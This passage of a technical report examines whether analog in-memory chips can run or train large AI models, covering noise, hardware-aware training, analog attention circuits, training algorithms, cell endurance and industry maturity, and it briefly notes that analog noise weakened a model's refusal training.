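Stacked memory would help analog chips' rivals too. Dhingra, Pal and colleagues (2026) designed a stacked accelerator for mixture-of-experts models, described in *ThAME*, that computes near the memory instead of inside it. They estimate it would be up to 15.7 times faster and 9.8 times more energy-efficient than competing designs. So if dense 3D memory arrives, some of the benefit will be available without analog arithmetic.

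### Where the errors come from

Even if a model fits, the chip does not store exactly the weights its developer intended. Programming error is the difference that remains after writing. The chip sets a cell, reads it back and corrects it, over and over, but stops with the conductance still slightly off. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, give a formula that IBM researchers fitted to measurements of their HERMES chip. For a weight *W* in a column whose largest weight is *M*, the standard deviation of the error is

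σ = c₀*M* + c₁|*W*| + c₂|*W*|²/*M* + c₃|*W*|³/*M*²

For weights below 0.292 of the largest, the four constants are 0.014, 0.224, −0.72 and 0.952. Above that they are 0.012, 0.245, −0.54 and 0.40. Putting in a few values shows which weights suffer most:

| Weight, relative to the largest | Error, relative to the largest weight | Error, relative to the weight itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 30% |
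| 0.5 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 11.7% | 12% |

Small weights have the largest relative error, and a single unusually large weight makes this worse by pushing all the others into the lower part of the conductance range. Each column adds up hundreds of products, so much of the random error cancels, but not all of it.

Read noise makes a cell's current vary slightly each time the chip uses it. Conductance drift is a slow change in a cell's conductance after programming, and phase-change cells in particular conduct less over time. If every cell lost exactly 10% of its conductance, the chip could correct its outputs by dividing them by 0.9. But if some cells lose 5% and others 15%, dividing by a single number can't correct for all of them.

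Programming error stays fixed until someone rewrites the cells, and it differs from chip to chip. Two chips loaded with the same model therefore run slightly different versions of it. Büchel and colleagues simulated this with Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion parameters. The digital version scored 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With HERMES-like noise, the model averaged 58.5% over ten simulated chips, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so some chips could be noticeably worse at arithmetic than others.

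### Training a model to tolerate the errors

Hardware-aware training adds errors like these during training, so that the final weights work despite them. Büchel and colleagues applied it to Phi-3-mini and to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They did not have the original training data, so they first had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text. They then trained a copy of the model to reproduce the original's word probabilities while software randomly disturbed the copy's weights, typically by 2 to 3% of the largest weight in the column. The software also rounded inputs and outputs to 8 bits, as the converters would.

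After every training step, the software also clipped the largest weights, which helped more than the noise did. With the extreme values gone, the remaining weights spread over more of the conductance range, where the relative error is smaller.

The whole procedure used less than 1% as many tokens as the models' original training, but for Phi-3-mini it still took 96 older Nvidia V100 GPUs about 230 hours. Increasing the number of tokens from 1 billion to 20 billion brought strong gains, but going beyond 20 billion added little.

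The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, medicine, reasoning and mathematics. The 4-bit digital models, which also use 8-bit inputs, are the fairer comparison because many operators already shrink their models this way to save memory.

| Version | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, digital at 16 bits | 70.0 | 45.5 |
| Original with simulated analog noise | 62.0 | 35.7 |
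| After hardware-aware training, with noise | 66.2 | 40.9 |
| Digital at 4 bits, retrained for it | 65.7 | 40.2 |
| Digital at 4 bits, best conversion without retraining | 67.6 | 42.4 |

After training, the analog versions scored 3.8 and 4.6 points below the 16-bit originals and about the same as the 4-bit ones. That may be good enough for a chatbot that answers simple questions. On GSM8K, where problems take many steps, the gap was larger, at 8.6 points for Phi-3-mini and 15 for Llama. Current AI agents work through tasks hundreds of steps long, and an error at any step can spoil the rest. Scores on short questions may therefore understate how much worse an agent would perform, but these experiments did not test that.

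Noise also weakened some of the models' safety training. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests in digital form but 73% with analog noise. The retrained version refused about 81% with noise. So a safety evaluation of a digital model doesn't fully cover a copy that someone loads onto an analog chip without adapting it.

All of these scores come from simulation. Büchel and colleagues based their noise model on a real chip, but it covered mainly programming error, and they tested drift and read noise on only two benchmarks. They also assumed that digital circuits would do the attention calculations in 16-bit precision. They wrote that researchers had validated hardware-aware training on physical analog chips only for image-recognition and recurrent networks with fewer than 50 million parameters. The evidence at that size is good. *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*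 reports that a network using all 64 cores of IBM's HERMES chip exactly matched its software version's score.

### Larger models and less retraining

Retraining every model for analog hardware would be a serious obstacle for a company that releases a new one every few months. Training only a small set of added weights takes less computation, and *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B. On a reasoning test with simulated noise, accuracy rose from 38% to 71%, still about 15 points below the digital version. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) uses the same kind of added weights with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and also allows for errors in the calculations that adjust those weights.

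Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by transforming the numbers in each layer so that the analog hardware distorts them less. Suppose a layer produces four outputs, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The converters have to cover a range up to 8. Before loading the weights, the method mixes them so that the array produces four numbers of size 4, one of them negative. The converters then have to cover only half the range, so their steps can be half as large, and digital logic undoes the mixing afterwards. Mixing also evens out the stored weights, so that one large weight no longer forces the others into the bottom of the conductance range. The method also subtracts the average input beforehand, and digital logic adds back its known contribution.

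The gains are large for a change that requires so little. In a simulation of RRAM arrays with 6-bit converters, one day after programming, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 27.0% without the method and 72.2% with it, compared with 74.4% in digital form. An image-recognition model rose from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% in digital form. The 6-bit resolution is also encouraging, because a converter's energy use rises steeply with its resolution. But nobody has yet shown this on a physical chip, where the errors may differ from the simulated ones.

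Most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model tolerate analog errors well because they sit in experts that each process only a few tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues simulated two such models, OLMoE (7 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMoE (16 billion), and found that the sensitive parts were those that process every token, such as the attention weights and the final layer, which is used to choose the next word. In OLMoE, putting only the attention weights (3.9% of the total) on analog hardware did more harm than putting only experts (81.5% of the total) on it.

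The researchers therefore propose running the always-active parts digitally, together with the experts whose weights are largest. They estimated the energy this would take for OLMoE when serving 32 requests at once:

| Parts of OLMoE on digital hardware | Tokens per joule | Average score, HERMES-like noise | Average score, 2.5 times that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10.6 | 63.2 | 63.2 (no analog parts) |
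| Nothing | 23,949 | 61.1 | 49.7 |
| Always-active parts (5.4% of weights) | 124 | 62.0 | 56.7 |
| Always-active parts and a quarter of the experts (28.7%) | 36 | 62.5 | 59.6 |

Moving 5.4% of the weights to digital hardware reduces the energy advantage from more than 2,000-fold to about 12-fold. Moving a quarter of the experts as well reduces it to 3.4-fold. Amdahl's law applies here again, so a claim that analog hardware is a thousand times more efficient may be true only of a version of the model that is too inaccurate for its users. The all-analog version was also the slowest in this estimate, at 768 tokens per second, compared with 4,220 for the digital version and almost 50,000 for the hybrid with 5.4% digital weights.

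### The trouble with attention

Attention lets a language model use earlier words when it chooses the next one. For each token, the model computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new query by the keys of all earlier tokens to give each one a score, then adds up their values in proportion to the scores. The weights that produce the three lists are fixed and could be stored in a crossbar. But each token has a new key and value, which the model adds to a growing store called the KV cache.

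Cells that suit fixed weights are a poor choice for this cache. In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) consider non-volatile memory too slow, too energy-intensive and too short-lived for it. Suppose the hardware keeps the latest 1,024 tokens and overwrites the oldest with each new one. At 100 tokens per second, it rewrites every cell about once every ten seconds, so a cell that survives a million rewrites would fail after about four months of continuous use.

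Converters are another difficulty because, as Ulmann and colleagues point out, the number of attention scores grows with the length of the text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 144 attention units, called heads. With 1,024 tokens to look back on, each head produces 1,024 scores, so the model would need about 147,000 conversions per token for the scores alone.

Leroux and colleagues designed an attention circuit that avoids both problems. It stores keys and values in gain cells, which hold a charge on a small capacitor and use a separate transistor to read it without draining it. These cells can be written quickly and rewritten a great many times.

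For each new token, the circuit replaces the oldest key and value with new ones, written using eight possible voltage levels. It then applies the query to the array of keys as pulses of different lengths. The currents add up as in any crossbar, and a small circuit turns each total into a pulse that is longer for a higher score. These pulses drive the array of values, so the scores never pass through an ADC. A counter then measures the final pulses, and digital logic adds up the results from several arrays. The sequence takes 65 nanoseconds.

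The circuit computes a modified form of attention. Each layer covers a window of 1,024 tokens, uses numbers of only three to five bits, and replaces softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into proportions, with a simpler one that needs no total over all the tokens. An existing model therefore has to be adapted. Leroux and colleagues first trained GPT-2 further with these limits but with exact multiplication. They then rescaled the numbers in each layer to suit the gain cells, which multiply only approximately, and trained the model again. In simulation, the adapted model averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public GPT-2 and 41.5% for an ordinary version they trained from scratch in the same way. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 51.7%, 55.1% and 50.2%, respectively. The analog circuit therefore did no worse in simulation than digital attention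 with equal training, but both sizes of GPT-2 are tiny by current standards.

Leroux and colleagues estimate that, for attention alone, the circuit would be 100 times faster than an Nvidia H100 and use 70,000 times less energy. They put the energy for 12 attention heads at about 73 nanojoules per token, which implies about 5 millijoules for the H100. An H100 running at its full rated 700 watts would use close to that much in the 6.5 microseconds it would need. The comparison thus seems to attribute the power of an entire GPU to one token of a very small model, which would leave most of the GPU idle. In a busy data centre, many users would share that power, and the ratio would be far smaller.

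A capacitor also loses its charge. In ordinary silicon, the simulated cells decay with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. At the circuit's full speed, GPT-2's 12 layers take 0.78 microseconds per token, so the oldest of 1,024 tokens still has 85% of its charge. But the rest of the model also takes time, and at 100 tokens per second, the charge would drop to about 14% before the next token arrived. Cells with oxide-semiconductor transistors hold their charge about a thousand times longer, so it would fall that far only by the end of the 1,024-token window. Leroux and colleagues argue that some fading may be harmless, because certain digital models are designed to give older tokens less weight.

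The size of the cache is a harder problem. The GPT-2 design needs about 19 million gain cells. Leroux and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, needs an 8-gigabit cache for one user, which is about 500 million numbers at 16 bits each. Every additional user needs another cache, whereas all users share the weights. The design also has a window of only 1,024 tokens. Each layer passes information to the next, so the 12-layer GPT-2 can indirectly draw on about 12,000 tokens, but some current models accept a million. For now, most designs leave this part of attention to digital circuits, as Büchel and colleagues and Karfakis and Gupta both assume.

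### What analog chips can run today

It is feasible to run networks of up to about 50 million parameters on analog chips for speech recognition, sensor monitoring and image recognition. A network of this size fits on one MLX300-sized chip, researchers have matched digital accuracy on physical hardware, and many of these networks don't use attention.

The case that analog chips can run language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters is partial. The simulations suggest that these models would lose a few points of accuracy on short questions if attention ran digitally. However, no memristive chip announced so far could hold one, and even Llama-3.2-1B would need about 20 MLX300s. A charge-domain card like the EN100 can hold a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters because it stores the weights outside its arrays, but doing so also limits it to about ten tokens per second. EnCharge has not yet published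 accuracy results for the card.

Analog chips cannot yet run the largest frontier models. Storing the weights alone would take thousands of today's chips, and the models' long contexts would require far larger attention circuits than anyone has designed. The evidence on accuracy also covers only models of up to 16 billion parameters, about a sixtieth the size of a trillion-parameter model. A country limited to analog chips with built-in weights could use them for cameras and voice controls, but it would need digital processors for a capable chatbot or coding agent.

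## Judging whether analog chips can train frontier models

Training demands much more of analog memory cells than inference, because it keeps changing the weights. *Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog in-memory hardware could train neural networks 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently than GPUs. So far, though, experiments have been small. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) survey the field and find no experiment with every layer on analog arrays that is larger than their own, which trained a language model with 123.6 million parameters in simulation. That run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and about 20 tokens per parameter. The threshold in the revoked American executive order, 10²⁶ operations, is about fifty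 million times higher.

### What training adds to inference

Training performs three kinds of multiplication in each layer, and inference only the first. Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, explain how a crossbar can do all three:

1. In the forward pass, the crossbar multiplies the inputs *x* by the weights *W*, as in inference.
2. In the backward pass, it multiplies the errors at the layer's outputs, *δ*, by the same weights with rows and columns swapped. The circuit applies voltages where it normally reads currents, and reads currents where it normally applies voltages.
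3. In the weight update, each weight changes by *η* × *x* × *δ*, using the input on its row and the error on its column. The learning rate *η* is a small number that keeps the changes small. The full table of these products is called an outer product.

For example, if the inputs are 1 and 2, the errors are 0.5 and −0.1, and the learning rate is 0.01, the weights in the first row change by 0.005 and −0.001, and those in the second row change by 0.010 and −0.002.

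A crossbar can make these changes without calculating the products first. Circuits at its edges turn each input and each error into a random train of pulses, with more pulses for larger numbers. A cell changes by one small step only when a pulse on its row coincides with a pulse on its column. If the row carries a pulse in 50 of 100 time slots and the column in 40, the pulses coincide in about 20 slots (0.5 × 0.4 × 100), so the cell changes by about 20 steps. Because all the cells change at once, a large grid takes no longer to update than a small one.

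But the cells respond imprecisely. A chip checks and corrects every cell when it loads a finished model, but doing so at every update would take too much time and energy, so most training schemes send the pulses without checking the result. The steps also need to be small. Gokmen and Haensch simulated cells with a range of about 1,200 steps, but real cells can be much coarser. In *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*, Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) tested RRAM cells with an average range of only 8.8 steps.

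### Why uneven steps mislead gradient descent

In most memristive cells, a pulse up followed by a pulse down does not return the weight to its original value. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) traces this asymmetry to the physics of the cells. In RRAM, the conducting filament forms and breaks unequally, and in phase-change memory (PCM), crystallising and disordering the material are not symmetric processes.

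Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, use a simple model of such a cell. If the training algorithm requests a change Δ*w* in a weight *w*, the actual change is

Δ*w* − |Δ*w*| × *w*/*τ*

where *τ* is the largest value the cell can reach. Suppose *τ* is 1 and the weight is 0.5. A request for +0.1 raises it by only 0.05, to 0.55. A request for −0.1 then lowers it by 0.155, to 0.395. The two requests cancel, but the weight has lost a fifth of its value. Repeating the pair pulls it further towards zero, which in this model is the symmetry point, where steps up and down are equal.

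Cancelling requests are common in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, adjusts the weights after each example or small batch. Near the best value of a weight, some examples push it up and others push it down. Suppose the best value is *w*\*, and each example's gradient is *w* − *w*\* plus or minus some noise *s*, with equal probability. If the noise is larger than *w* − *w*\*, the average change per step is

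−*η*(*w* − *w*\*) − *η* *s* *w*/*τ*

The weight stops moving, on average, when this equals zero, at *w* = *w*\*/(1 + *s*/*τ*). With *w*\* at 0.5 and both *s* and *τ* at 1, it settles at 0.25, half the correct value. This settling point doesn't depend on the learning rate, so smaller steps don't help, whereas on a digital machine they would reduce the error from noise. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that plain gradient descent on asymmetric cells leaves an error that further training cannot remove.

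The effect is large even in simple tasks. Gokmen and Haensch found that a small simulated network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 2.0% of the test images after digital training, but about 15% after training on asymmetric cells. They also found that uneven steps do little harm if they are symmetric, because when steps up and down shrink by the same amount as a weight grows, only the learning rate changes. Coarse steps are more serious, since *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) shows that rounding to a few levels also contributes to the lasting error.

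### Tiki-Taka and its successors

Gokmen and Haensch designed an algorithm, Tiki-Taka, that tolerates asymmetric cells. It splits each table of weights between two arrays. Array A collects recent gradients, and array C holds slowly changing weights. The network uses *γ*A + C as its weights, where *γ* is a fixed number.

Before training, the chip sends each cell alternating pulses up and down until it settles at its symmetry point. It then copies that conductance to a reference cell and subtracts the reference from every later reading, so that the symmetry point counts as zero. Training repeats five steps:

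1. Run the forward pass on the combined arrays.
2. Run the backward pass on the combined arrays.
3. Apply the outer-product update to A only.
4. After one or more examples, read a single column of A.
5. Add a small multiple of that column to the same column of C, and move on to the next column the next time.

The pull towards zero does little harm in A, because zero is the right value when the gradients cancel. If many examples agree, they push a cell in A away from zero, and although its value may be too small, its sign shows which way the weight should move. C receives far fewer updates, so it drifts much less. Once C reaches a good value, the gradients cancel, A falls back to zero and C stops changing.

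In the digit-recognition simulation, Tiki-Taka reduced the error from 15% to about 2%, matching digital training. On a second image network, the error fell from about 8% to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for digital training. A network trained to predict the text of *War and Peace* also improved, but it matched the result for perfectly symmetric cells only after the researchers cut the read noise tenfold. Tiki-Taka needs twice as many arrays, though designers could stack them. It also took 15% to 67% longer on the networks without shared weights. It does not directly suit PCM, whose cells change gradually in one direction and abruptly in the other.

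Wu and colleagues (2024) later proved that Tiki-Taka removes the lasting error under their model of a cell. Their proof assumes a correct zero point, but real reference cells rarely hold one that accurately. In *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) tested the second version of Tiki-Taka, which adds a digital store to filter out noise before it reaches the weights. Accuracy dropped once the references were off by about 5% of the cell's range, and programming errors in RRAM are usually at least 5 to 10%.

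Rasch and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, called chopping, periodically reverses the sign of the gradients going into A and restores it on reading. Suppose the true gradient is *g* and the reference error is *o*. A normal reading gives *g* + *o*. A reading during a reversed period gives −*g* + *o*, which becomes *g* − *o* after the sign is flipped back. The two sum to 2*g*, so the error cancels. This version tolerates reference errors of up to about 25%.

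The second remedy, AGAD, also uses chopping but does not use reference cells. Instead, a digital circuit keeps a running average of recent readings and treats it as zero, which avoids errors from badly programmed references. In simulation, AGAD trained an image-recognition model with 4.3 million parameters.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues ran AGAD on physical RRAM for the first time. They trained two 2×2 arrays, one for gradients and one for weights, to reproduce a target set of weights, and the final mean squared error was 0.005. The cells' symmetry points shifted from cycle to cycle, which is good evidence that a moving reference is necessary. But a task with four weights cannot show whether errors would build up through the dozens of layers of a large model.

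### Keeping the weight updates digital

A hybrid does the forward and backward passes on analog arrays but calculates the weight updates digitally. *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, an earlier study, describes a version that accumulates the updates digitally before writing them to the cells. Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that large models need the precision of digital updates because gradients from different examples mostly cancel. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the sum is 0.1. Rounding both to whole numbers gives 10 and −10, and the update disappears. In an all-digital test, they found that storing weights or activations (the numbers passed between layers) in 8 bits did almost no harm, while storing gradients in 8 bits ruined the training.

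Their hybrid adds up the gradients for a whole batch and passes the total to AdamW, a standard optimiser, which calculates how far to move each weight. A digital buffer accumulates these changes until they are large enough to apply to the cell. For example, if the cell's smallest step is 0.001 and each batch adds 0.0003, the buffer reaches 0.0012 after four batches. The chip then sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.0002 in the buffer.

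An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the buffer matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer questions, with part of the model on simulated analog arrays. Given a perfect input signal, the model scored about 48% with the buffer and 35.5% without it. Without the buffer, two different optimisers produced exactly the same score, which suggests that hardly any updates reached the cells. Although the model has 8 billion parameters, they trained only about 1.3 million added weights, in 6 of its 32 blocks.

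Wu and colleagues trained five language models from scratch, with 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters. They modelled the cells on measurements of electrochemical memory (ECRAM), which changes its conductance by moving ions. *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the conductance of such cells as changing linearly over hundreds of levels, so they suit training much better than ordinary RRAM.

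The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell in proportion to *N*^−0.231 for the analog models and *N*^−0.238 for the digital ones, where *N* is the number of parameters. The analog models therefore improved with size almost as quickly, but they were worse at every size. In one mid-sized comparison, the loss was 4.87 for the hybrid analog model and 4.55 for the digital one. On the fitted curve, the analog model would need to be about a third larger to close that gap. If its training data grew in proportion, training would take about 1.8 times as many operations.

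That would matter little if each operation used a hundredth of the energy, but the simulations don't show that analog chips would save any energy. They assume 16-bit converters at the inputs and 9-bit converters at the outputs, and leave out the energy, area and time these converters would use. The scaling curves are also based on a single run at each size.

| Work | Method | Largest training experiment | Evidence |
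|---|---|---|---|
| Gokmen and Haensch | Tiki-Taka | About 235,000 weights, digit recognition | Simulation |
| Rasch and colleagues | Chopping and AGAD | 4.3 million weights, image recognition | Simulation |
| Lee and colleagues | AGAD | Four weights, copying a target | Physical RRAM |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning with a digital buffer | About 1.3 million added weights in an 8-billion-parameter model | Simulation |
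| Wu and colleagues (2026) | Hybrid with digital weight updates | 123.6 million parameters, language | Simulation based on measured ECRAM |

Physical experiments have used far more than four weights. Wu and colleagues cite one from 2015 with 165,000 phase-change synapses. But they note that such experiments commonly rely on off-chip computers or laboratory instruments for part of the work, and that nobody has yet shown a backward pass and optimiser on one chip in a form that would scale.

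Even a perfect hybrid could reduce the resources needed for training by at most a factor of about three. On a digital machine, the forward pass, the backward pass and the calculation of weight gradients take about the same number of operations, so about a third of the arithmetic would remain even if analog arrays did the first two using no time or energy. A developer would also still need many digital processors, which matters if export controls restrict them.

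The digital part could also slow down the rest of the chip. Rasch and colleagues estimate that, for an array of 512 by 512 cells, AGAD would take 62 nanoseconds per example to update the weights, and a hybrid about 3,000. The forward and backward passes would take about 40 nanoseconds each. If every layer had its own arrays and all the layers worked on different tokens at the same time, one copy of a model could process 15 trillion tokens in about 25 days with AGAD, or 18 months with the hybrid, ignoring attention and other digital work. Adding digital circuits could speed up the hybrid, but it would make the chip more like a GPU.

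GPU clusters speed up training by splitting each batch across many copies of the model. An analog machine would need a separate set of arrays for each copy, and the copies would gradually diverge because their cells respond differently. *On the Convergence Theory of Pipeline Gradient-based Analog In-memory Training* (2024) identifies the reliance on large parallel batches as an obstacle for in-memory hardware. It studies an alternative in which different layers process different examples at the same time, although some gradients then come from outdated weights.

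### How many updates a cell can survive

Memory cells wear out, so the number of updates matters as much as their accuracy. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 940,000 updates if the chip updates the weights after every batch of 16 million tokens, but 15 trillion if it updates them after every token.

Not every update sends a pulse to every cell. Rasch and colleagues counted the pulses in simulations of a small image network trained with AGAD. The busiest cells in the gradient array received between 0.5 and 4 pulses per example, while the busiest cells in the weight array received between 0.0002 and 0.0004. If a token counts as one example and a large model behaves similarly, the totals for 15 trillion tokens are as follows:

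| Where the pulses go | Pulses or updates per cell |
|---|---|
| Weights in a hybrid, updated once per batch | Up to about 940,000 updates |
| Weight array under AGAD | 3 to 6 billion pulses |
| Weights updated directly after every token | Up to 15 trillion updates |
| Gradient array under AGAD | 7.5 to 60 trillion pulses |

Endurance varies so much between devices that only order-of-magnitude estimates are useful. RRAM cells typically last between a million and a billion full rewrites, and PCM cells last about a hundred million to a billion. The best laboratory examples of both have reached around a trillion. Capacitors store charge without rearranging material, and ordinary capacitor-based memory can survive more than a thousand trillion writes. Training pulses usually change a cell only slightly, so they may wear it less than a full rewrite does.

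By these figures, a hybrid that updates once per batch is feasible with memristive cells. A cell that lasts a million updates would survive about one training run, and one that lasts a billion would survive about a thousand. The digital buffer would also let many cells skip most updates, though a large change may take several pulses.

Updating memristive cells after every token is not feasible because even the most durable cells would wear out long before training ended. The Tiki-Taka algorithm and its successors greatly reduce wear on the weight array, but that array still receives more pulses than typical RRAM or PCM can survive, and the gradient array receives trillions.

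Capacitors could work for the gradient array. Rasch and colleagues suggest them for AGAD because this array has to hold a value only while the chip processes roughly 100 to 1,000 examples. At the speeds above, 1,000 examples take about 0.14 milliseconds. The silicon gain cells that Leroux and colleagues designed for attention would lose only about 3% of their charge in that time, because their decay has a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A machine that trained entirely in analog form might therefore use capacitors for gradients and longer-lasting memristive cells for weights, but nobody has built one at a useful size.

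### What the Peking University solver and the AX100 speed up

A different kind of analog chip solves matrix equations, finding the unknown list *x* in A*x* = *b*. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) describes one from Peking University. The solver connects an RRAM array to amplifiers in a feedback loop, which settles at an approximate answer in one step. In one test, that answer was accurate to only about 2.4 bits. A second set of arrays, which stores the matrix more precisely, then multiplies it by the approximate answer to measure the remaining error. The first circuit solves for a correction, and the process repeats.

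The same method works with single numbers. To solve 7*x* = 10, suppose the rough circuit multiplies by 0.15 when it should divide by 7. Its first answer is 1.5. Since 7 × 1.5 is 10.5, the remaining error is −0.5, and the circuit gives a correction of −0.075. The new answer is 1.425, and another round gives 1.42875, close to the true value of about 1.42857. A rough circuit can therefore produce an accurate answer if the chip measures the remaining error accurately.

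Using memory cells that each store only 3 bits, Zuo and colleagues solved problems with matrices of up to 16 by 16 numbers at 24-bit precision, comparable to the 32-bit arithmetic of ordinary processors. They estimate that the approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors, though the thousandfold speed advantage depends on future improvements (Peking University, 2025).

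Anatrix integrated this research into a single chip, the AX100, and sent the finished design for manufacture (tape-out) in October 2026. RFID世界网's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, gives the company's figures. The chip draws about 80 milliwatts, so a solution that takes under 100 nanoseconds uses less than 8 nanojoules. The company also tested its method on two small models. It reduced the resources needed for parameter updates by 92% for a 2.93-million-parameter autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs data) and by 56% for a 2.72-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

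These savings apply to second-order optimisation. Ordinary gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to choose each step. A second-order method also uses its curvature, so it can take longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions. Zuo and colleagues give the update as

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* H⁻¹∇J

where *θ* is the list of parameters, ∇J is the slope and H is a table of curvatures. Calculating H⁻¹∇J means solving a matrix equation. For 2.72 million parameters, the full table would have more than 7 trillion entries, so practical methods use much smaller approximations. Solving those equations is the step that the AX100 could speed up. Other hardware would still have to run the forward and backward passes and calculate the gradients.

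At frontier scale, calculating the gradients takes far more computation than inverting matrices. With batches of 16 million tokens, the gradients take about 96 million operations per parameter for each update. Inverting a matrix with 10,000 rows takes about 2 trillion operations. For a layer with 10,000 × 10,000 weights, that is 20,000 per weight, or about 0.02% as much as the gradients. Even if practical methods needed many such inversions, eliminating all of that computation would save little. The chip could help more with small models and small batches, where updates are a larger share of the computation. Second-order methods can also reduce the number of steps a training run needs, but a developer with large batches could already get that benefit on digital hardware.

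### Generating samples for reinforcement learning

Analog chips could contribute to reinforcement learning before they can handle the rest of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, so the chip that does it doesn't need to perform a backward pass or weight update.

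The share of work that could move depends on how many attempts the developer generates for each one used in training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains on one in four, generation accounts for 8 of every 14 operations, or 57%. Generation often takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, because the model produces tokens one after another.

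The analog chips would need updated weights as training progressed. This is easy for charge-domain chips, which load their weights from ordinary memory, but memristive chips would need repeated reprogramming. Training only a small set of added weights, as Li and colleagues did, could reduce the reprogramming, though they tested the method with worked examples, not reinforcement learning.

Analog errors would also make the attempts come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. If each token's probability is off by a random 1%, the errors partly cancel, and the probability of a 1,000-token attempt is typically off by about a third. If every error goes in the same direction, the attempt's probability is off by a factor of about 20,000. The developer can recalculate the probabilities on a digital machine and give each attempt a corrected weight in training, but this works poorly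 when the two models differ a lot.

All this depends on analog chips being able to run the model, and none can yet run a frontier model. If analog chips could, a developer with a limited supply of digital chips could reserve the digital ones for training. In the example where the model generates four attempts for each one used, moving all generation to analog hardware would let the same digital chips support about 2.3 times as much reinforcement learning.

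## Estimating when analog hardware could matter

No analog chip can yet run or train a frontier model, but governments write chip rules to last for years, so it matters how soon that could change. One way to estimate this is to identify the stage of development analog hardware has reached, look up how long earlier technologies took to get through the remaining stages, and adjust for how analog hardware differs from them. The estimate still depends on judgement, but readers can see which step they disagree with and change it.

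### Six stages from memory cell to data centre

| Stage | What has to exist | Analog examples in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A single cell that holds and changes its value reliably | Electrochemical cells for training |
| Array | A grid of cells that computes, often with laboratory instruments around it | Three-tier stacked RRAM; the 2×2 arrays that ran AGAD |
| Chip | Cells, converters and digital logic working on manufactured silicon | IBM's HERMES, MEGATRON, TetraMem's MLX200 |
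| Product | A chip that customers can order and program | Mythic's M1 |
| Volume | Repeat orders for millions of chips a year | At most, small chips for voice and sensors |
| Data-centre deployment | An operator serving many users from analog hardware | None announced |

Some recently announced hardware is less advanced than it sounds. TetraMem's MLX300 and Anatrix's AX100 have only taped out, so neither will reach the chip stage until working silicon comes back. Weebit Nano, which develops RRAM technology, showed an in-memory computing board at a trade fair in November. *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) reports that the board is for AI researchers and comes with a programmable chip and sample code. The board belongs at the chip stage, even though outsiders can use it. EnCharge's EN100 falls between chip and product, because the company has announced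 it but nobody has reported a shipment.

Analog chips for voice and sensors are furthest along. In 2022, the Beijing company Witmem announced mass production of a flash-based analog chip for earphones and watches. Such chips are far too small to run a language model.

A hybrid chip is only as mature as its least mature part. Two figures that Mythic cites are not evidence that anyone has made analog processors in volume. Mythic points out that manufacturers have shipped 150 billion units of the type of memory cell it uses, but those cells were sold as ordinary memory. It also advertises more than 25 million automotive chips on its website, but those contain digital processors designed by Videantis, a company Mythic bought in 2026.

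### Mythic from 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, Mythic (2021) announced a $70 million investment, bringing its total funding to $165.2 million, and said it would use the money to speed up plans for mass production. According to press releases collected by Vision Systems Design, its products that year were the M1076, a chip with a peak speed of 25 TOPS, and a card that reached 100 TOPS on less than 25 watts. The company reportedly ran out of money in November 2022. News items on the investment-tracking site Parsers VC say it survived by raising $13 million in March 2023.

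Taner Ozcelik, a former Nvidia manager, became chief executive in 2024. In December 2025, Mythic (2025) announced a further $125 million in a round led by the venture firm DCVC, with investors including Honda and the defence company Lockheed Martin. DCVC's *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall* shows that the first-generation chip still runs at 25 TOPS. Mythic's best-known product had therefore not become faster in four years, although the company says it rebuilt its architecture and software in that time.

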